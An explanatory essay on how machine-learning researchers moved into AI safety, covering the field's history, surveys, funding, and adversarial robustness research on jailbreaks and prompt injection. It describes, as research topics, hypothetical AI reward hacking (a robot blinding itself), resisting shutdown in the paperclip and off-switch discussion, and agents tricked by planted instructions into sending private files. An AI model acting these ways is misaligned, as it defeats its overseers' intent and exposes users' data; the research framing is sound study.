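# Mainstream machine-learning researchers and lab engineers who moved into AI safety work

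## Safety research before the newcomers, and what counts as moving into it

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Ten years ago it was a small and slightly disreputable specialty. Most researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, had nothing to do with it. Since about 2020 many have joined the field, including researchers who studied language, the failures of image classifiers or the inner workings of neural networks, and engineers who had built large models. Some changed what they study, while others may have mainly changed how they describe it. Still others may count as safety researchers without having changed either, because the meaning of "safety" widened to include work they were already doing. Telling these cases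 apart requires knowing what the field was like before they joined and what its terms mean.

### Terms

*AI safety* is the central term and the least settled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report in *What Is AI Safety?* that there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of it. An uncontroversial example is testing whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and preventing it from doing so. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, as when engineers train a chatbot to answer a question instead of continuing the text with more questions. In many recent papers it means only training a model on human preferences. *Capabilities research* mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more, for example by building a model that writes better code.

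People often treat safety and alignment as the same thing, which Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers a serious mistake. For a self-driving car, "get into the right lane before a turn" is a requirement, a statement of what the designers want. The safety rule forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user to speed up, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the requirement and still hurt somebody. Similarly, a model that obeys its user perfectly is well aligned with that user, but dangerous if the user is a poisoner. Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety at all, which is harder to accept if the hazard in question is a powerful system pursuing the wrong goal.

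A *threat model* is a description of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and what they are able to do. One for a face-recognition lock might assume a burglar who can wear patterned glasses but cannot alter the software. The term comes from computer security, and Khlaaf has doubts about using it in safety research, because security protects a system from its surroundings while safety protects the surroundings from the system. In safety research, the cause may be the AI system itself.

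*Robustness* is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or deliberately altered. In a podcast interview, Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Dario Amodei, who had worked at the Chinese company Baidu and at Google, gave the example of a speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms, which does very well on them but terribly on accents or noise. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a trained model, such as which parts of a network respond to dogs' ears in a photograph. *Natural language processing*, or NLP, is the academic study of how computers handle human language. Machine translation is one of its oldest problems.

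### A small field with its own institutions

The older worry was existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes speculation up to about 2000, then more formal argument, and increasing experimental work only after 2014. The two dominant figures of the middle period were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

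Bostrom and Soares both reasoned about an advanced AI as an agent that picks whatever action best serves its goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who interferes. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not help, because the machine can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to convert the planet into equipment for counting them again. Soares and colleagues found a similar problem with the off switch. If the agent gets too little value from a shutdown, it resists; if it gets too much, it behaves so that its overseers have to press the button; if the designers make it indifferent, it has reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. These arguments were theoretical, and nobody had a system to test them on.

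There was also little money. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations working explicitly on the existential risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Oxford institute, and about $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them just hired, and the estimate for OpenAI and Google Brain was between a half and one and a half. The company figures are rough because they rest on conversations and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. Under that assumption, someone who left a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI would count for roughly ten times as much spending as before.

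A few donors funded this work. Most of the money for technical research in universities came through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also distributed funds from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, the year the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley.

Outsiders had trouble finding the results of safety research. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, complained that much interesting work appeared only on preprint servers or in blog posts and their comments, where other researchers could easily miss it and duplicate it. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research for security reasons. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study that follows the community into the 2020s, finds that web forums, career advice, forecasting and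 prize competitions hold it together, and that many of its convictions come from effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building a separate community, these researchers escaped the drawbacks of academia but may also have lost some of its strengths.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who worried early about human extinction from AI, recalls in *Diary of a doomer* how the field reacted when Stuart Russell began to speak about the danger in 2013. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but deep-learning researchers dismissed him as old-school. By 2016, Krueger recalls, open mockery had mostly given way to polite lack of interest. This is one advocate's memory, but it fits public remarks from the time. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation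 on Mars.

How small the field was, however, depends on how it is defined. AI Impacts counted projects that called themselves AI safety or that insiders pointed out, and excluded people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. Juric and colleagues instead searched by topic for papers from 1985 to 2019, including work on interpretability, robustness to attack, fairness and privacy, and found thousands. The keyword "machine learning" appeared 3,052 times and "fuzzy systems" 929 times, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Probably few of these researchers thought of themselves as colleagues of MIRI. Even before the newcomers arrived, then, a robustness researcher could count as working in AI safety by Juric's method but not by AI Impacts's.

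### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that tried to connect machine-learning research with warnings about machines smarter than people. Amodei, one of the two lead authors, told Conn that he had found a scattered machine-learning literature and, separately, the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He found the warnings thought-provoking but wanted researchers to stick for now to the kind of system that existed. Chris Olah, the other lead author, was blunter in his announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

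*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, the formal score that the system learns to maximise. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or the system may do damage because it has not yet learned enough, or has learned from the wrong data. The paper then describes five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

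The first is *negative side effects*. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Subtracting a penalty d(s, s₀), the distance between the room's present state, s, and its original state, s₀, would give it one, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It is better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, though standing still can also do harm, such as when the robot is holding something heavy.

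*Reward hacking* happens when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its own vision. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, because clean offices tend to use a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

*Scalable oversight* means supervising a system on work that people cannot check in full. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep telephones, but it would be impractical if it had to ask about every object on the floor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" frames this as a problem in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is judged on all of them. The paper proposes Atari games as a first test.

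*Safe exploration* asks how a robot can experiment with mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.

The last problem, *distributional shift*, generalises the failure of Amodei's speech recogniser. A model learns from data with distribution p and is then used on data with a different distribution q. It should perform well on q most of the time and detect when it is performing badly. One standard correction assumes that the relation between input x and output y has stayed the same, p(y|x) = q(y|x), and gives each training example the weight q(x)/p(x), so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. If p and q differ greatly, the weights vary so widely that the estimate is useless. The assumption is also untestable, so the model can fail without warning.

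The first two problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still resemble the paperclip machine, in that a system pursues a wrong objective to the letter, but they don't involve superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary and likely to lead to loose speculation. The paper mentions the off switch, on which MIRI had spent real effort, only in passing, under side effects. It instead offers problems with experiments that a graduate student could start on.

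*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) also drew a boundary around what counted as safety research. It said that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. Researchers who had studied distributional shift for years were therefore already working on one of the paper's safety problems. The paper put attacks on models and the transparency of models, the subjects of many later arrivals, in a separate list of related topics, alongside privacy and fairness. It included adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) in its main argument only because they might also fool a learned reward. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a later survey by Hendrycks and colleagues drew the boundary more widely, taking in monitoring and the effects of AI on larger systems.

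Krueger credits the paper and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy. Recruits came more slowly. Eight months after publication, AI Impacts still judged MIRI's agenda the largest coherent project in the field and was asking for senior researchers to take up the new agenda.

### Five features and three cases

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This is a good definition but a weak test of whether somebody has moved into the field, because an aim is hard to observe and anyone can add a sentence about harm to an introduction. The label is also valuable because, as they point out, a field's boundaries affect who works with whom, what reviewers value, and whom the public and officials treat as experts.

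Five features of the work itself are easier to inspect: its research question, its threat model, its method, the result the researcher would count as success, and the audience that reads it and can use it.

| Feature | Real change of research | Relabeling | Moved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | New | Same | Same |
| Threat model | New, or explicit for the first time | Same, or still missing | Same, but it now fits systems in use |
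| Method | Often carried over | Same | Same |
| Measure of success | New, to suit the question | Same | Same |
| Audience | Usually new | Often new | Grows without the author's doing |

Using an old method is no sign of bad faith, since the method is often what a newcomer has to offer. A new audience proves little, because anyone can submit a paper to a different workshop. The measure of success is probably the most telling of the five, because it determines what a researcher tries to improve. The table's last two columns are nearly alike, so the paper alone isn't enough to distinguish relabeling from a moved boundary. That also requires looking at what AI systems now do and where people use them.

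Ines, an invented researcher, is studying in 2018 which small misspellings flip the verdict of programs that classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Her threat model is a mischievous reviewer who can change three letters and see the program's answer but not its code. She runs an automated search through possible misspellings, measures the share of verdicts that flip, and publishes for NLP researchers.

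Suppose that in 2024 Ines starts studying AI agents that read a person's email and act on it, and asks whether a stranger can write a message that makes the agent send out private files. The stranger can write anything but cannot tamper with the model. Ines still searches automatically through wordings and reuses much of her old code. But her research has changed, because an attack now succeeds only if files leave the computer, and a defence counts only if it holds against an attacker who knows how it works.

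Suppose instead that she goes on flipping film reviews, with the same search and the same count, and that her new paper opens with a paragraph on trustworthy, aligned AI and goes to a safety workshop. The experiments tell a reader nothing about serious harm that the 2018 paper did not. This is relabeling, and it need not be dishonest; Ines may sincerely think that all reliability is safety. (Presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety is a further charge, known as safetywashing.)

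In the third version, Ines does nothing. Companies release language models to the public and add a small filter to each one that blocks requests about weapons. The filter is a text classifier of the kind she studied, and a person who wants to get past it can change a few letters and see whether the request goes through. Her old threat model describes that person almost exactly, and safety researchers start to cite the 2018 paper. The field has expanded to include her work. How much of her work now counts depends on whether the misspellings that fool a review classifier also fool the filter, which someone has to test. If nobody has tested this, and Ines now adds her paragraph on trustworthy AI, she belongs partly in each of the last two columns.

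## Why mainstream researchers took up safety

Papers rarely say why their authors chose to work on safety. Evidence about their motives comes mostly from recollections, surveys and the terms of funders' grants. Worry about AI is the best-documented motive, and several teams have tried to measure it. Access to models is the least documented, with little evidence beyond what researchers tell journalists.

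### Alignment became useful

David Krueger gives the fullest account. He was always surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered the kind of foundational puzzle that scientists usually enjoy. He says a practical difficulty finally drew them in. Around 2020, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 already had many of the abilities that people now expect of a chatbot, but using them took specialised skill. Alignment methods made those abilities available to everyone else. The methods relied on reward modelling, in which engineers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the first model rates highly.

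Research into safety problems in existing kinds of AI had been growing slowly for some years, and interest surged in 2020. For a while, students wanted to work on alignment while their professors called it a waste of time. Krueger remembers having that conversation half a dozen times at every conference, and had seen the same disagreement in the early days of deep learning. Within a few years, the field had accepted alignment as a core technical problem. He sums up the new default attitude as "of course there is an alignment problem, but it's not an existential risk". Most newcomers in this first wave did not seriously consider the danger of extinction.

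Krueger had mixed feelings about their arrival. He had done early work on reward modelling, and had insisted that a research agenda on it point out how little the method does to establish that a system is trustworthy. He also found it increasingly hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. He feared a halfway stage at which alignment works well enough to make AI very useful but not well enough to make it safe.

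The second change he describes began in 2021 and grew stronger in 2022. Professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had started telling him they were seriously worried about human extinction and asking what they should do. It was by no means everyone. The subject was still somewhat taboo, and worried researchers would drop hints to see how a colleague reacted before saying more.

This is one participant's recollection, and it includes no counts. Krueger also has a stake in the story, since it ends with the field coming round to his opinion, and frightened professors were presumably more likely to seek him out than relaxed ones. His claim about the first wave is easier to believe, because he would surely have preferred to report that the arguments about extinction had won people over. If he is right, many people took up safety work because it was useful, without changing what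 they were trying to do. Someone who began training models on human preferences in 2021 because it made the models work better could call the same experiments alignment research, and by then most of the field would have agreed.

### Worry

The best early check on Krueger's memory is a survey from mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) invited anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) answered. Among those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), with its benefits and risks, should be "a significant priority for NLP researchers". The survey deliberately left AGI undefined. A smaller share, 36%, agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause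 a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

That is a lot of concern for a field that had recently treated the subject as fringe, but the figure may understate or overstate it. Several respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a bar and said they would have agreed to something milder. But a person who thinks the chance is one in fifty could also honestly call it "plausible". The sample was also skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter, where arguments about AGI were hard to avoid.

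Michael and colleagues also asked people to guess how others would answer. On average, they guessed that 47% believed bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Their guesses about the importance of AGI were close to the real split. So if researchers kept quiet about AGI, as Krueger says, it was probably not because each of them thought they were alone.

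The most quoted figure on extinction comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 people invited replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because some of the questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates researchers' worry, though nobody knows by how much.

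For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey. To avoid leading respondents, they asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by careless or mistaken use with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. Another 4% named alignment and control. On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey; the 4,260 people in the final dataset are about 4% of those invited. The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024.

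O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the safety field's preoccupation with extinction. It is a fair measure of what comes first to researchers' minds, but it doesn't conflict with the earlier surveys. The same researcher could agree with the statement about nuclear war, give human extinction a 5% chance, which was the 2023 median, and write "misinformation" in the blank box because she is certain that fake videos will spoil the next election. The blank box may be the most informative about why people change fields, since what worries somebody most seems a better guide to how they will spend the next five years than a small probability they give when asked.

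Two further surveys help to explain why researchers can believe that AI poses serious risks without making those risks a priority. Bao and colleagues, whose work O'Donovan's team summarises, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%. They classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about safety were also the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or it may be that only people who are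 already worried seek them out, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which.

Opinion has probably shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The survey asked about policy, so its result is not a continuation of the earlier series. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic's essay about AI systems that build better AI systems, describes the mood at a safety event in October 2026. University researchers remain somewhat wary of prediction because the field damaged its reputation in the past by promising too much. But it has become very hard to find a concrete task that they are sure AI will not manage soon. Some of them say that AI will soon surpass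 people at every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as they did before.

### A letter from inside the companies

The same gap between belief and behaviour appears among the people who build the models. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and a later version of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386.

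The signatures are strong evidence of worry because many of the signatories had something to lose by signing. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, whose job is to make models more capable. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote, unusually for someone in his position, that the companies were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

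The request signed by more than 1,200 AI workers is not evidence that any of them changed their work, because signing committed no one to a different project. The request is also conditional, since the tools are meant for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) wrote in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories include heads of capabilities research and people who already led safety teams, such as Anca Dragan at Google. Some signatories also explain why worried researchers might not change careers. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Anyone who believes that has reason to ask governments for a general slowdown, but little reason to think that leaving a job would cause one.

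An earlier statement, which Krueger initiated in 2023, has the same limits, since agreeing with it requires very little. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives endorsed its single sentence, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In a poll two months later, 70% of 1,001 American voters also agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

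### Money

The field spent $6.6 million in 2016. Between January 2024 and late 2025, a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $205 million to groups and researchers concerned with advanced AI, according to Transformer, a publication whose main backer is Coefficient Giving. US government agencies had shown little interest in funding alignment research, so professors who wanted to pay students to do it had few other sources of money.

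Some of this money came from grant programs openly aimed at newcomers. In December 2023, OpenAI announced its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants program. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who would be working on it for the first time. Proposals had to address the alignment or safety of AI systems more capable than humans, and OpenAI listed interpretability and scalable oversight among the suitable topics.

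Open Philanthropy's February 2025 call for proposals was larger, at about $40 million, and broader. Proposals had to fit one of 21 research areas, including several in adversarial machine learning and the study of models' internals, where mainstream researchers already worked. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of no more than 300 words. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million and computing time. Its agenda restated alignment problems in terms from other disciplines, including computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science, so that specialists with no background in safety could see where to begin.

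Funders who list eligible topics mostly check whether the research question fits. A researcher who already studies attacks on models can qualify by adding a new opening paragraph to an old project or by redesigning the project around a serious harm, and the two awards look alike from the outside. The funding calls also came at least three years after the surge that Krueger describes, so they did not start it, though they may have sustained it and shaped what people worked on.

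Money could even put researchers off. Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher at New York University who co-wrote the 2022 survey and has called himself an effective altruist, wanted more organisations to recruit established machine-learning researchers into alignment. But he expected one contest to look "pretty fishy" to them, even if the judging was fair, because it offered large prizes based on subjective criteria and drew its panel from the small core of the safety community. He also thought that clumsy, arrogant presentations of the basic arguments were turning academics away.

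### Access to models

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a respectable language model on a few graphics processors. In 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000, and only its developer could examine its internal workings. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 82% expected companies to produce the most-cited work of the next ten years, and 74% thought private firms already had too much influence on the field.

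Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models, and that their work seems less relevant without access. They may overestimate the advantage, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do. But from about 2022 companies also tightened control over what their staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, said the review process affected which projects people were willing to start.

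This better explains why a researcher might join a company than why they would join its safety team. The link to safety is probably indirect. Universities can't train a leading model, but an academic can often look for ways to make a finished one misbehave with only the public version and some ingenuity. That makes the failures of other people's models an attractive subject for academics who can no longer compete on capability, whether or not they think about extinction.

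### Students

When Krueger's colleagues were calling alignment a waste of time, their students wanted to work on it, and student demand has since become hard for departments to ignore. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Some of that growth must come from the general rush into AI, and many applicants had no earlier research field to leave, but they all need supervisors. Bowman, who had trained researchers for about eight years, thought most of the hard-to-fill jobs in alignment required ordinary research skills more than brilliance. Experienced supervisors can teach those skills.

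Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety has since become a "super, super hot topic". She and Sarah Wiegreffe have written that NLP researchers with no particular fear of AI have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that the safety community favours, for practical reasons, including students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

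## Robustness researchers: from altered images to language model safeguards

Researchers in adversarial robustness study how a model behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. For years, their standard demonstration was to alter the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a network that had recognised the cat labelled the picture "guacamole" instead. The field has since turned to language models and attempts to get dangerous material out of them. This problem sounds much closer to AI safety but is much harder to study well.

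### The image problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the older problem into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. L is the loss, which is high when the network is confidently wrong. The attacker tries to maximize the loss by choosing δ, a change to the image, from a set S of allowed changes. E averages that worst-case loss over all the images. The trainer then looks for the θ that minimizes this average.

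A common choice of S lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range. Computers usually store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the attacker can change every value in the picture at once. To find a damaging change, Mądry and colleagues worked out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, moved each value a small step in that direction, pulled back any that had passed the limit, and repeated. To defend the network, they trained it on the altered images instead of the originals.

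Success was easy to measure. Everyone agrees that the picture shows a cat, a computer can check that no value moved by more than 8, and the score is the share of test images that the network still gets right. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained got 46% right against their strongest attack. They took this as a sign that secure networks were "within reach". But researchers usually can't compute the exact worst case, so they test against the best attack they have, and the score may fall when someone finds a stronger one.

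*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for studying inputs altered to make a model fail. Some attackers are real, such as criminals who want to get a malicious file past a malware detector. The gap between humans and machines is also interesting in itself, since a network that beats people on ordinary photographs can do far worse than them on altered ones. The reason closest to safety is that random testing can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. If a determined adversary searches for a failure and cannot find one, that is much better evidence that the system is reliable.

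In the same guide, Carlini and colleagues conceded that a limit on pixel changes is a poor match for real threats. They defended it by arguing that a model which cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. A bad score is therefore evidence that a model is unsafe, but a good score is not comparable evidence that it is safe.

### An attacker who knows the defence

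The most valuable thing these researchers brought to safety is the rule that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work published in 1883. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

Researchers learned to insist on testing each defence with an attack designed against it, because many defences had only seemed to work. Some scrambled the signal an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. The standard attack then failed and the score went up, but the images that fooled the network still existed, and an attacker who knew about the scrambling could find them another way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore called for adaptive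 attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and designs anew if the defence changes.

Two years later the rule had become standard, but defences were still failing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had tried to follow the rule. No single attack would have broken them all, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. So the newcomers brought a skill as well as a rule, and the skill is harder to pass on because inventors have to sincerely try to break a defence they have spent months building.

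If researchers claim that a defence can withstand changes up to a certain size, an attacker who uses larger ones may learn something useful but has not broken it. Carlini and colleagues thought that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, a problem shared by many claims about safe AI.

### A place on the map

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had left attacks on models mostly in its list of related topics. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) moved them to the front of its agenda for safety in machine learning (ML). That agenda has four parts: robustness; monitoring, which means spotting hazards and misuse; alignment; and "systemic safety", which covers the surroundings in which people use AI, including their defences against hackers. Two of its four authors, John Schulman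 and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems". The other two, Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, had made their names in robustness, so some robustness researchers helped expand AI safety to include their own field.

Hendrycks and colleagues made a good case that learned rewards need the same kind of robustness as image classifiers, and that researchers should test them regularly for loopholes. In reward modelling, even without a human attacker, training pushes a language model towards any answer that the model of people's preferences overrates, much as an attacker searches for a picture that a classifier gets wrong. This connects altered images, such as the cat classified as guacamole, to one of the oldest worries in AI safety, that a machine will pursue a faulty objective exactly as specified.

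They also asked their colleagues to stop concentrating on small changes to pixels. A malicious program can get past a detector without resembling a harmless one, and someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Under this agenda, robustness research is part of safety, but its most popular form was too narrow. The paper reports no experiments, so it leaves open how much researchers can learn about rewards or malware from networks that resist pixel changes.

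### What language models changed

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a language model's safeguards and gets it to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaks and several related problems in large language models (LLMs) with the older problem of altered images. Javier Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other two authors are at ETH Zurich.

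Their first difficulty is that "harmful" has no formal definition. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with confident nonsense, it is unclear whether the attack has worked, and a non-expert may be unable to tell the nonsense from a usable design. Early studies searched the output for set phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge, leaving it to decide what counts as harmful. Many of these judges count anything except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. And if a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

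There is also no natural limit on what an attacker can type into a language model. Image researchers limited changes to the pixels because an attacker who replaces a cat with a photograph of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier; "dog" is now the right answer. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so there is no equivalent reason to restrict the input. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model, which would have been absurd in the image problem because anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

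Automatic searches for attacks also work less well on text than on images, because a word cannot be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find stronger attacks than programs do. This matters more for defenders than for attackers. When a defence against image attacks scored well, testers could check it by running a strong automatic search for the worst case, but a good score for a language model's defence may only mean that the attack was weak.

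Finally, results are hard to reproduce. Companies keep many of the leading models closed and update them without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

Other old problems have also become less precisely defined. "Unlearning" used to mean removing the effect of one training item so completely that the model matched one trained without it, and exact solutions existed. Now it often means removing a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody can say precisely what the resulting model should look like.

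One of the paper's cases is more encouraging. When a stranger plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, the stranger often has a definite goal, such as making the agent send an email, and a tester can check whether the email was sent. Ines took up this problem in 2024. The test environments take a lot of work to build and are still mostly simulated, and the attacker can write anything, but testers can again measure success by what happened. Measurement is difficult when they have to judge what a model writes, so it may get easier as more of the danger comes from what models do.

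### Is the field making progress?

The paper argues that robustness to tiny pixel changes remains largely unsolved after ten years of work. Because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, another ten years may achieve little. The title goes slightly further than the evidence, which supports the claim that researchers can't tell whether they are making progress. Most of the evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, though the paper appeared at a 2026 conference.

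Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that the field has finally started on the right problem, because everyone knew that pixel limits were artificial, and researchers chose to face real attackers when they could have invented similar limits for text. This is a fair point about relevance, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, since a classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give cats that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid some outputs altogether. But the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and someone has to recognise all of them.

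The most practical reply is that perfect robustness may be unnecessary, because a company can surround a model with filters and monitoring until failures become rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test complicated and secret systems, which is the situation Kerckhoffs' principle warns against. They respond to the claim that newer models are harder to attack by saying that the average attack may fail more often while the worst one still succeeds. As models become more capable, one success could do more damage.

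Later events fit both sides. In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its model Claude Mythos. The company described the jailbreak that had provoked a response from the US government as potentially narrow. If that is right, layered defences have made attacks less general, which is real progress in the average case, but a narrow failure can still be serious enough to prompt government action.

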